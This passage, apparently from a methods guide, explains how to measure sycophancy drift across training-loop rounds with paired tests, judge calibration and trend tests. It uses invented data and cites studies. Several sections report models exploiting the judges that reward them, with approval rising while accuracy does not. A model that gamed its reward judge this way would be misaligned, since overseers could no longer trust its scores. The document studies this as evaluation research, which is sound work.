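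Some prompts lead almost any model to flatter, and others hardly ever do. If the models from round 0 and round 4 answer different prompts, one may get more of the prompts that produce flattery. If both models answer the same prompts, these differences between prompts largely cancel. A paired comparison uses this by first calculating the change on each prompt.

To do so, the laboratory needs the verdict on every prompt in both rounds. Suppose they are as follows:

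| | Sycophantic at round 4 | Not sycophantic at round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic at round 0 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not sycophantic at round 0 | 48 | 272 | 320 |
| Total | 108 | 292 | 400 |

The change is +1 for the 48 prompts that flipped to sycophantic, −1 for the 20 that flipped back and 0 for the other 332. Write a = 48/400 = 0.12 and b = 20/400 = 0.05 for the shares that flipped each way. The calculation is then:

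- average change: a − b = 0.07, or 7.0 points
- variance of the changes: a + b − (a − b)² = 0.17 − 0.0049 = 0.1651
- standard error: √(0.1651/400) = 0.0203, or 2.03 points
- 95% interval: 7.0 ± 1.96 × 2.03, or 3.0 to 11.0 points

The unpaired interval was 1.1 to 12.9. Pairing raised the z-value from 2.3 to 3.4 with the same replies and the same average change. The laboratory would have needed about 865 prompts per round to match this precision without pairing.

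The general formula shows where the gain comes from. For scores A and B on the same prompts,

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

The variance of the per-prompt difference here is 0.1600 + 0.1971 − 2 × 0.0960 = 0.1651. The covariance is positive because the two models tend to be sycophantic on the same prompts. Pairing does not remove prediction noise, since each model draws its replies separately, so some of the 68 flips would have happened even if the model had not changed.

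The totals of 80 and 108 do not determine the paired interval. It depends on how many replies flipped in each direction:

| Flipped to sycophantic | Flipped back | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 58 | 2.98 | 1.2 to 12.8 |
| 48 | 20 | 2.03 | 3.0 to 11.0 |
| 28 | 0 | 1.28 | 4.5 to 9.5 |

The first row is close to what we would expect if the two rounds' replies were unrelated. In the last row, no prompt moved in the opposite direction. Readers who see only the published percentages cannot tell these cases apart, so a report on a loop should include the flips or, better, the verdict on every prompt. Miller recommends publishing paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

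The sign test is an even simpler paired method. It leaves out the 332 prompts whose verdict did not change and tests whether the other 68 were equally likely to flip in either direction. If they were, a split at least as uneven as 48 to 20 would have a probability of about 0.001. Wang shows that the sign test, the bootstrap and the paired standard error give nearly the same answer on large samples. With few flips, the exact sign test is safer because it does not rely on the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that paired CLT and bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small test sets, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two models being compared.

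Pairing strengthens the evidence for a net shift in this run, but not enough to support the claim of an increase at every round. Between rounds 0 and 1, the count rose by only two replies. Even in the best case, where two replies flipped to sycophantic and none flipped back, the one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.25. The same is true of the step from round 2 to round 3.

Related prompts can also cancel most of the gain from pairing. If the 400 prompts are 100 scenarios in four wordings, and the changes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is again 1.9. The standard error of the change rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and the interval widens to 1.5 to 12.5, almost as wide as the unpaired one. This calculation uses the correlation between the changes, which may be smaller or larger than the correlation between the scores themselves.

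The laboratory could compare all five rounds at once, since they were scored on the same prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to several models through repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether they all have the same true average. With only two models, this test is equivalent to the paired comparison. It does not use the order of the models, so it would give the same result whether the five rounds' scores shifted steadily or the same scores came in a zigzag order.

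All these intervals leave out variation between training seeds and treat the judge as fixed, although its errors may change as the model's style changes. Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

### How much pairing and averaging gain in practice

Wang measured paired noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many evaluations and found that when two models have similar scores, the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model's scores, p(1 − p). The standard error of the difference is therefore about the same as that of a single score, whereas an unpaired comparison would make it about 1.4 times as large. The invented example fits this pattern, with a paired variance of 0.165 and a round-0 variance of 0.16.

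Wang explains the pattern with a statistical model in which most questions are either easy or hard. The chance of success on each question follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. If two models have the same chance u on a question, their answers differ with probability 2u(1 − u), which averages exactly p(1 − p) over the distribution. In this idealised case, all the paired noise is prediction noise, so averaging more answers could remove it.

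Real pairs of models come fairly close. Wang found that paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise, which makes pairing and averaging especially effective together. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang gives these typical values for a model with a score of about 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
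| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In another example, closer to a training loop, Wang compared two training runs, A and B, that started from the same model. B scored higher than A on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified throughout training. But an unpaired bootstrap put A ahead in many of the resampled sets of 500 tasks, so it could not separate the two runs. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z of 1.7, just above the one-sided 5% threshold. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of the model raised z to 3.5. Averaging five independent results can multiply z by at most √5, from 1.7 to 3.8, so this gain is close to the maximum.

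Averaging over neighbouring versions works when the model changes little between them. In a loop with five rounds, it would blur the trend the researcher wants to measure. Sampling more replies from each round's model avoids this. Suppose that in the invented example the prediction variance is 0.065 in both rounds. The two rounds then contribute 0.13 of the paired variance of 0.165, and the remaining 0.035 is data variance. Five replies per prompt would reduce the standard error of the change from 2.0 to √((0.035 + 0.13/5)/400), or 1.2 points. If the average change stayed at 7 points, its interval would be about 4.6 to 9.4.

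All of Wang's measurements come from evaluations that score answers as right or wrong, and Wang did not correct for related questions. The pattern may not hold for behaviours such as sycophancy, where training could have opposite effects on different kinds of prompts. The laboratory should therefore calculate the paired error from its own models' replies and use Wang's rule only as a rough check.

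### What a smooth curve can hide

Wang argues that when every round uses the same prompts, the differences in score between neighbouring rounds show only prediction noise. They don't show the effect of the choice of prompts, because that affects the whole curve at once. Researchers who judge a training curve by its smoothness, as they often do, therefore leave out this source of error when they find a rise of 8 points convincing because neighbouring rounds differ by only a point.

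In a paired comparison, a set of prompts that is harder or easier than average adds little error, because the difference cancels between rounds. The remaining data noise arises because training affects some prompts differently from others. Suppose the user claims to be an expert in half of all possible prompts, and the model starts at 50% sycophancy on both kinds of prompt. Each round raises sycophancy by 10 points when the user claims expertise and lowers it by 10 points when the user does not, so the average across all possible prompts stays at 50%.

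A researcher who happens to pick 18 prompts with an expert and 12 without will find average levels of 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 58%. With enough replies per prompt, these averages will form an almost perfectly straight line, and repeating the evaluation on the same prompts will reproduce it. The rise is real for these 30 prompts, but it results from the chance selection of prompts and does not hold for prompts in general. More than a third of random 30-prompt sets would show a shift of at least 8 points in either direction.

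The score rose 40 points on 18 prompts and fell 40 on 12, so the paired standard error of the average change is about 7 points. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 22, which includes zero. Testing the first and last models on new prompts would be a more direct check.

The wobble in a training curve is a fair guide to the total uncertainty when prediction noise is much larger than data noise. In Wang's SWE-bench comparison, the paired data error was only about a sixth of the prediction error, so the wobble captured nearly all the noise. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the prediction error to a sixth, making the two errors equal. The total error would then fall only to about a quarter of its original size, even though the curve would wobble a sixth as much.

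## Changes in measurement that look like changes in behaviour

In the invented example, the paired comparison put the rise in the score at 3 to 11 percentage points. The score might have risen because the model flatters users more, or because the judge makes different errors, the evaluation software behaves differently, or some replies no longer make sense. Testing more prompts would narrow the interval but would not separate these causes.

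### A judge whose errors change

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly sycophantic replies that it marks as sycophantic. Its false-positive rate is the share of other replies that it marks by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula that links them to the score:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

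Suppose the true rate stays at 20% and the sensitivity at 90%. If the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 8%, the score rises from 19.6% to 24.4%, although the behaviour has not changed.

Errors of this kind could produce the whole invented data set. Suppose 80 of the 400 replies are truly sycophantic in every round, and the judge always catches 72 of them:

| Round | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked (of 320) | False-positive rate | Total marked |
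|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 8 | 2.5% | 80 |
| 1 | 72 | 10 | 3.1% | 82 |
| 2 | 72 | 24 | 7.5% | 96 |
| 3 | 72 | 26 | 8.1% | 98 |
| 4 | 72 | 36 | 11.3% | 108 |

Errors that stay constant across rounds do less harm, because they shrink a trend but cannot create one. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2.5% in every round, the observed change is 0.875 times the true change, so a true rise of 8 points appears as 7. The same applies to a judge whose verdicts on the same reply vary at random, provided it is equally unreliable in every round. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a sycophancy judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for one reply grew from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature one, but its average scores ranked the replies equally well at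 every temperature.

A judge's errors can change when training alters the style of replies, because style affects its verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two answers, then changed something that should not matter, such as the answers' order or tone. They measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed when they sent the same prompt again. Swapping the answers' order gave a bias of 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024, but at most 6% for five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

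Other biases remain. On maths and science questions, padding and emotional rewrites lowered the 2026 judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%, even though they had been instructed to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas the 2026 judges penalised them, so a loop that makes replies longer could raise the score under one judge and lower it under another. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges also preferred answers with markdown formatting 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators on a small sample.

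Correcting for answer length can reverse a trend. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to beat answers from Llama-3.1-70B and tested it after 100, 300 and 500 training steps. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares answers with those of a reference model, rose from 43.5% to 46.6% and then 47.8%. Its length-corrected win rate fell from 36.2% to 35.4% and then 31.9%. Both trends come from the same three models, so a researcher could claim steady improvement or steady decline by reporting only one of them.

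### Loops that train against a judge

The danger is greatest when the judge that measures the behaviour also supplies the reward. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers and train on the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that matched the answer key went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%.

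Judges that took no part in the training also accepted wrong answers more often, with the false-positive rate rising from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model and from 48% to 57% for a Llama model. A second judge is a useful check, but its agreement therefore does not prove that the behaviour changed. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. The inflation was much smaller when the model reasoned normally, because there were fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

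Training against a judge does not always make its scores less reliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the gap between a judge's scores and the true accuracy stayed flat throughout training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), all the models eventually received nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained them. Evaluation by a separate, stronger judge confirmed the improvement when the training judge reasoned before scoring, but revealed severe exploitation of the training judge when it did not.

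### Checking the judge against people

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a judge's score by solving the misclassification formula for the true rate:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

People label a calibration sample to estimate the judge's two error rates, and the confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty from that sample. In one example, where the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 labelled examples, however many test prompts there are.

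The laboratory has to estimate the error rates separately for each round. In the table above, correcting round 4 with its own error rates gives (27 − 11.25)/(90 − 11.25) = 20%, which is correct. Using round 0's error rates instead would give (27 − 2.5)/(90 − 2.5) = 28%, enlarging the false rise from 7 points to 8.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with two unrelated models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind, with an interval from −17.3 to −7.9. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33 points. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful, and another correction method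 put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Successive rounds of one loop probably differ less than these two models, but the laboratory would need to check that.

That check is practical in the invented example. If people label 250 random replies from each of rounds 0 and 4, they will find about 200 non-sycophantic replies in each set. At the error rates in the table, the judge would have wrongly marked about 5 of these as sycophantic in round 0 and 22 in round 4, a difference too large to attribute to chance. People could also label all 800 replies from the two rounds, removing the judge from the comparison. The labellers should not know which round a reply comes from.

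### Time and order

Laboratories often evaluate each round as soon as it finishes, so later rounds also have later dates. Anything else that changes over time can then look like an effect of the loop. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had several judges score the same answers from ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them an average of 8.33 out of 10, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, gave them 7.64. A laboratory that switched between these judges halfway through a run would see scores fall by about 0.7 points, even if the model being trained stayed the same.

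Keeping the judge's version fixed and setting its temperature to zero reduces the randomness in its verdicts but does not eliminate it. Under those conditions, Ayyagari found that two scorings of the same answer disagreed in 0.13% to 9.7% of cases, depending on the judge and benchmark. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, temperature zero reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate of changed verdicts only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

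A model's output may also drift while its weights stay fixed. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, measured how strongly models concentrate their probability on a few tokens, from 0 (all tokens equally likely) to 1 (one token certain). In a planned check, the score changed with the order in which the models generated the texts, by about 0.000015 per text (p < 10⁻¹⁴). Over 1,000 texts, this drift would reach 0.015, almost twice the gap of 0.008 between the three main model families on ordinary prompts. Hryszko suspects that the state of the hardware or changes in numerical precision caused it, and recommends shuffling prompts and temperatures. Shuffling would also stop differences between prompts from looking like drift.

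A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by saving every reply and scoring all the rounds together at the end, in shuffled order and without round labels. Any drift in the judge then affects every round about equally. If the way replies are generated might drift too, the laboratory should save the model from each round and generate new replies from all of them in mixed order. Running the judge on the laboratory's own hardware is safest, because providers withdraw old versions. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison when the cloud platform retired an older Gemini judge during the study.

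### Random draws that repeat every round

*Break Step* describes a trend caused by the software that samples the model's text. Its restarted loops used eight small language models. In each round, a model continued 4,200 Wikipedia paragraph openings, and a filter kept 2,100 of the texts for training. The main score was the share of four-word sequences that were unique, which falls when texts repeat the same phrases.

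The experiment varied two properties of the sampling seed: whether all the prompts in a batch shared it, and whether it returned in every round. All four combinations ran on two models, with these scores at rounds 0 and 3:

| Seed rule | Shared by all prompts | Same every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Fresh | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
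| Fixed for each prompt | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Independent | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Only the combination of sharing and replaying caused the collapse. Seven of the eight models ended between 0.045 and 0.38 with a replayed seed, but at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. Most conditions ran only once, but these differences are far larger than the 0.017 difference between repeated runs with the same seed.

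The cause lies in how the software picks tokens. At each position in the text, it draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and chooses the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. With a shared seed, every prompt gets the same random numbers, so a token with a very small number wins in many texts at once. If the token has probability p and its random number is x, the share of texts in which it wins is

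w = e^(−x(1 − p)/p)

Averaged over all values of x, w equals p, so nothing looks unusual in a single text. But if p is 10% and x is 0.05, the token wins in 64% of the texts, and training on those texts raises its probability. *Break Step* uses a simplified model in which each round closes a fixed fraction of the gap between p and w. If that fraction is 20% and x stays at 0.05, the token's probability rises from 10% to 21%, 33% and then 45% over three rounds. If x is new each round, the changes in probability average zero.

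In the fastest-collapsing runs, a single phrase appeared in 99% to 100% of the texts after three rounds with a replayed seed. When the same final StableLM-2-1.6B model generated texts with independent seeds, its score rose from 0.15 to 0.82, so much of the apparent loss came from replaying the seed during sampling. But the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts because the model had learned it during training. In a sycophancy loop, the repeated phrase could be a compliment.

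Some drift remained with independent seeds. In five of the eight models, the texts became longer and their perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts them, increased. The increases in perplexity ranged from a third to about a doubling. This slower drift needs a different explanation, such as errors that build up from round to round.

Changing the shared seed every round slows the problem but doesn't remove it. In two of three longer runs, one phrase still reached 15% and 30% of the texts, respectively, by round 8. The recommended remedy is a different seed for every prompt in every round. The mistake also occurs in practice. In one round of the training data that Kazdan and colleagues released from a similar loop, three quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times.

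### Ceilings and scales

Scores near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so a constant influence can seem to speed up or fade. The log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), has no such limits. On this scale, the hypothetical rise from 20% to 27% is a change of 0.39. The same change would take a score from 2% to 2.9%, from 50% to 60%, or from 95% to 96.6%. If the log-odds rise at a steady rate, a score that starts near 0% therefore climbs slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

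Measuring in log-odds instead of percentages doesn't affect the order of the overall rates, since the log-odds rise whenever the percentage rises. But the choice of scale can reverse the direction of a change when researchers average over prompts. Suppose a model's rate of sycophancy falls from 50% to 40% on one prompt and rises from 90% to 98% on another. The average rate falls from 70% to 69%, while the average log-odds rise from 1.10 to 1.74. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

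A judge's rating scale can hide changes too. One of Ayyagari's judges gave the ten models an average of 9.58 out of 10, which left little room to show improvement. Ratings can also bunch in the middle. In a separate test, *Elo-Evolve* had a model rate creative writing from 1 to 5, and its ratings rose by only 0.028 for each extra point from human experts. When the model compared two texts directly, it chose the one the experts preferred 55% to 64% of the time. Unchanged scores from such a judge are poor evidence that behaviour stayed the same. Before starting the loop, the laboratory should test whether the judge can distinguish replies that people consider clearly different.

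### Garbled replies and leaked prompts

A trait score can rise because the model's replies are becoming garbled. For example, a judge might count a reply as sycophantic if it fails to correct the user's mistake, which would include any garbled reply. If 10% of replies become garbled and the rate among the others stays at 20%, the score rises from 20% to 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%. A scoring rule that counts garbled replies as non-sycophantic would instead lower the score to 18%.

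This is a realistic risk in loops, and Roe and colleagues also report losses of coherence. In *Break Step*, three models produced incoherent text within three rounds even with independent seeds, while their diversity scores stayed close to 1. By round 3, 93% of one model's texts contained long runs of symbols. Perplexity was also unreliable. It rose from 104 to 669 by round 2, then fell to 319 as the text turned into repetitive punctuation. Researchers should report a direct measure of coherence alongside the trait score and read a sample of replies from every round. They should also give the trait score both for all replies and for only the coherent ones, because excluding garbled replies can change the mix of prompts.

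Test prompts can also leak into the training data, for example when a loop collects replies to the prompts the laboratory uses for evaluation. Suppose 40 of the 400 prompts leak, and sycophantic replies to them rise from 8 to 36 while nothing changes on the other 360. The total rises from 80 to 108, the same as in the invented result. The laboratory should keep its test prompts out of training. Testing the first and last models on new prompts can reveal a leak.

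A gap between results on training and test prompts can also come from different sampling settings. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on maths problems with a judge's verdict as the reward. One model's accuracy rose from 24% to 39% on the training problems but did not rise on unseen problems. However, the test on the training problems used random sampling, while the test on unseen problems always took the most probable token. With random sampling, accuracy on the unseen problems also rose, by 13 points. The model had mostly learned to give its most common answer more often, and that answer was no more likely to be right than before training.

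### Control loops

A control loop repeats the training without the ingredient that supposedly causes the shift. It uses the same starting model, number of rounds, amount of data, sampling software and judge. If the score rises equally in both loops, the ingredient does not explain the rise.

Zhou ran a control that rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of for the judge's approval. With the judge's reward, the acceptance rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. With the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than one point. This is good evidence that the judge's reward inflated the acceptance rate.

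Wang's control gave a more mixed result. Under the judge's reward, neither of two models became detectably more accurate on unseen problems. With a reward for correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward explains its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its lack of progress may have had little to do with the judge. The same early shift towards favourite answers also appeared in the control, so the judge's reward did not cause it.

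The right control depends on the claim. A random reward can serve as a control for testing whether the content of the reward matters, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek study. To test whether sycophancy in one round increases sycophancy in the next, the control could train on new replies from the starting model in every round, which removes the feedback but keeps the rest of the procedure.

Suppose the laboratory runs this second control and finds 102 sycophantic replies out of 400 at round 4, or 25.5%. Both loops began with the same model, so the estimated effect of the feedback is the difference between the final models' scores, 27.0 − 25.5 = 1.5 points. If the paired standard error is again about 2 points, the 95% interval runs from roughly −2.5 to 5.5. The score rose in the original loop, but the laboratory would have little evidence that feedback caused the rise.

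A control loop that leaves out an ingredient cannot cancel measurement errors which that ingredient causes. If feedback makes replies warmer without making them more sycophantic, and the judge mistakes warmth for sycophancy, the sycophancy score will rise only in the original loop. The people who check the judge therefore need to label replies from both loops.

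## Tests for a trend across the rounds of one run

Suppose the laboratory has checked its judge and sampling software and trusts the five scores of 20.0%, 20.5%, 24.0%, 24.5% and 27.0%. Comparing round 4 with round 0 supports a net shift but leaves out the three rounds in between. Testing each step separately uses all the rounds but has very little power. A trend test combines all the rounds into one number, which is large when later rounds tend to score higher than earlier ones.

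The tests below all have the null hypothesis that nothing changes from round to round. Rejecting it shows that the scores tend upwards, but cannot establish that they increase at every round. For example, if the shares had been 20%, 26%, 22%, 25% and 27%, the slope test with binomial error, described below, would give a one-sided p-value of 0.03 despite the 4-point fall at round 2.

### Counting pairs of rounds

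The Mann-Kendall test uses only the order of the scores. The researcher compares every pair of rounds and counts +1 if the later score is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. The total is called S. The five scores in the invented example form ten pairs, and the later score is higher in all ten, so S = 10.

The one-sided p-value is the share of possible orderings that give an S at least as high as the one observed. Under the exchangeable null, the scores differ only by chance, so each of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orderings of five different scores is equally likely. Only one ordering gives S = 10, so its p-value is 1/120, or 0.0083. Four more orderings, each with one pair of neighbours swapped, give S = 8, so the p-value for S = 8 is 5/120, or 0.042.

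The US environmental agency's guide to data analysis, EPA (2006), applies the test to the measurements 5, 6, 11, 8 and 10. The last value is twice the first, but in two of the ten pairs the later value is lower. S is therefore 8 − 2 = 6, and the p-value is 0.117.

The test is still valid when every round uses the same prompts. If those prompts happen to provoke a lot of flattery, all five scores rise together and their order stays the same. But the test is invalid if chance changes in the model carry over from one round to the next, because they make neighbouring scores more alike than distant ones.

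Scores based on counts are sometimes tied. If round 3 had produced 96 sycophantic replies, the same as round 2, S would be 9. The scores would then have only 60 distinguishable orderings, and the p-value would be 1/60, or 0.017. For long series, researchers use a normal approximation. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from a US national laboratory, gives the variance of S for n scores as

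Var(S) = ( n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − Σ t(t − 1)(2t + 5) ) / 18

where the sum runs over groups of tied scores and t is the size of each group. The test then compares (S − 1)/√Var(S) with the normal distribution when S is positive. For the five untied scores this gives a p-value of 0.014, noticeably different from the exact 0.0083. EPA uses the approximation from about ten measurements. Gilbert, in *Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring*, prefers exact tables up to 40. Most training loops are short enough to need the exact calculation.

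Machine-learning researchers also use the Mann-Kendall test to sort data. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (Pan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find correctly labelled images in a data set with many wrong labels. During training, the method tracks how far the model's confidence in an image's label exceeds its confidence in each other class. It keeps the image if the test detects a rise in every one of these gaps. Successive confidences from one model depend on each other, so the test's threshold does not guarantee an error rate, but existing training methods performed better with the selected images.

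### The smallest p-value a short loop can reach

The number of measurements limits how small the Mann-Kendall p-value can be:

| Measurements, including round 0 | Possible orderings | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p | Pairs that may be in the wrong order at the one-sided 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | Cannot pass |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.0083 | 0.017 | 1 |
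| 6 | 720 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 2 |

A loop with two rounds after the starting model yields three measurements, which are too few to reach a p-value of 0.05. Shares of 20%, 50% and 80% would give the same p-value of 1/6 as shares of 20.0%, 20.1% and 20.2%. Testing more prompts would not lower this p-value, although it could show clearly that the three models differ. With four measurements, the trend is significant at 0.05 only if they are perfectly ordered and the researcher chose a one-sided test in advance.

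The test also has little power when most of the change comes early. Suppose the first round raises sycophancy from 20% to 27% and the later rounds leave it there. With enough prompts, round 0 will have the lowest score, which contributes +4 to S. The order of the other four scores is random. S reaches 8 only if those four contribute at least +4, which happens in 4 of their 24 possible orderings. The laboratory would detect this large change only 17% of the time, however many prompts it used.

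### Monotonicity scores

Some researchers report a rank correlation between round and score without a p-value. Kendall's tau is S divided by the number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's ρ has the same range and uses the difference d between each score's rank and its place in the sequence:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

*FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish-language tests, uses ρ to choose tasks on which scores improve reliably during training. A task qualifies if its ρ averages at least 0.5 over several training runs. That threshold would be far too low for a claim about five scores from one run. Of the 120 possible orderings of five scores, 27 have a ρ of at least 0.5, so chance alone would produce such a "trend" 22.5% of the time.

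A rank correlation also depends on how researchers score the model. *MaP* (2025) compares scoring methods on models saved during pretraining. On CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice test, tau between score and training progress was 0.910 when the models always took the most probable token and 0.500 when they sampled their answers. But on the coding test MBPP, sampling raised tau from 0.608 to 0.724. A low tau can therefore come from noisy scoring rather than uneven progress.

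*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) corrects for this noise in a study of how AI agents respond as a situation escalates. Its measure uses the total movement T, the sum of all rises and falls between neighbouring levels, and the net movement N between the lowest and highest levels. The difference T − N gives the size of the reversals, and is zero if the scores never reverse. The measure subtracts from T the reversals expected from sampling noise if the true rate never changed, then divides N by the result. If the observed reversals are no larger than expected, the measure is set to its ideal value of 1.

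A value of 1 is therefore not evidence of a trend. Suppose five rounds, each with 400 different prompts, gave 20%, 21.5%, 20%, 21.5% and 20%. The reversals add up to 6 points and the noise formula predicts 6.9 points, so this series would receive a 1 despite having no net change.

### The slope and its two standard errors

The least-squares slope uses the size of the changes as well as their order. For scores y_r at rounds r, with averages r̄ and ȳ, it is

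slope = Σ(r − r̄)(y_r − ȳ) / Σ(r − r̄)²

In the invented example, the numerator is 18 and the denominator is 10, so the slope is 1.8 points per round. Sen's slope, which EPA describes as an alternative insensitive to outliers, is the median of the slopes between all pairs of rounds. In the example, it is 1.9.

Testing the slope requires a standard error, and there are two ways to get one. The usual regression test estimates it from how far the scores lie from the fitted line. The line passes through 19.6, 21.4, 23.2, 25.0 and 26.8, so the scores miss it by 0.4, −0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2 points. The squares of these residuals add up to 1.90. Fitting the line uses up two of the five scores' degrees of freedom, which leaves three:

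- typical scatter: √(1.90/3) = 0.80 points
- standard error of the slope: 0.80/√10 = 0.25 points
- t = 1.8/0.25 = 7.2, with a one-sided p-value of 0.003

The other method calculates the noise from the number of prompts instead of from the scatter. Across all five rounds, 464 of the 2,000 replies were sycophantic, or 23.2%. If nothing changed between rounds, each round's share would have a standard error of √(0.232 × 0.768/400), or 2.1 points. The standard error of the slope is then 2.1/√10 = 0.67 points per round. The observed slope of 1.8 points per round gives z = 1.8/0.67 = 2.70, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0035.

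The standard errors differ because they cover different kinds of chance. The binomial calculation includes prediction noise and data noise, as if the laboratory had drawn new prompts every round, but leaves out any chance effect of training. The scatter includes prediction noise, any chance effect of training that differs from round to round, and any bend in the true curve. It leaves out data noise that moves all five scores together.

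Reusing the prompts probably explains part of the gap in this example. With independent noise of 2.1 points per score, the scores would lie this close to a line only about 7% of the time. If the prediction variance is 0.065, as estimated earlier, the noise that scatters the scores is √(0.065/400), or 1.3 points, and a scatter of 0.8 points is not unusual.

Luck may explain the rest, since three degrees of freedom give a very rough estimate of the scatter. In 95% of cases, the estimate falls between 0.27 and 1.77 times the true value. The t distribution allows for this with a higher threshold, so one-sided significance at the 5% level requires a t of 2.35, compared with a z of 1.645. This is why a t of 7.2 and a z of 2.70 have almost the same p-value.

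The regression test also assumes a straight line and independent, normally distributed errors of constant size, which a researcher can hardly check with five points. EPA recommends regression only as a quick screen for strong linear trends. In one of its examples, four points have a correlation of 0.865 but a two-sided p-value of 0.135. Gilbert adds that if successive measurements are correlated, the test can show a significant slope where none exists.

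### Testing the counts directly

The Cochran-Armitage test is the standard trend test for shares. It takes the number of sycophantic replies y_r out of n in each round and compares it with the number expected if every round had the pooled share p̄:

z = Σ r(y_r − n·p̄) / √( p̄(1 − p̄) × n × Σ(r − r̄)² )

Multiplying by r gives later rounds more weight. The pooled share of 23.2% implies 92.8 sycophantic replies per round. The numerator is

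0 × (80 − 92.8) + 1 × (82 − 92.8) + 2 × (96 − 92.8) + 3 × (98 − 92.8) + 4 × (108 − 92.8) = 72

The denominator is √(0.178 × 400 × 10) = 26.7, so z is again 2.70. The two values match exactly because the numerator and denominator are the slope and its binomial standard error, each multiplied by 4,000.

The Cochran-Armitage test assumes that the 2,000 replies are independent, as if each came from a different prompt. The laboratory used the same 400 prompts in each of the five rounds, so the replies are not independent, and differences between prompts largely cancel when rounds are compared, as in the paired comparison of rounds 0 and 4. The test still counts these differences as noise, so its z is too small here. Related prompts, such as several wordings of one scenario, can instead make z too large.

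The weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 suit a rise in equal steps. Other weights, known as ordered contrasts, suit other shapes:

| Expected shape | Weights for rounds 0 to 4 | z |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.70 |
| Each step half the one before | 0, 8, 12, 14, 15 | 2.45 |
| One jump at round 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2.55 |
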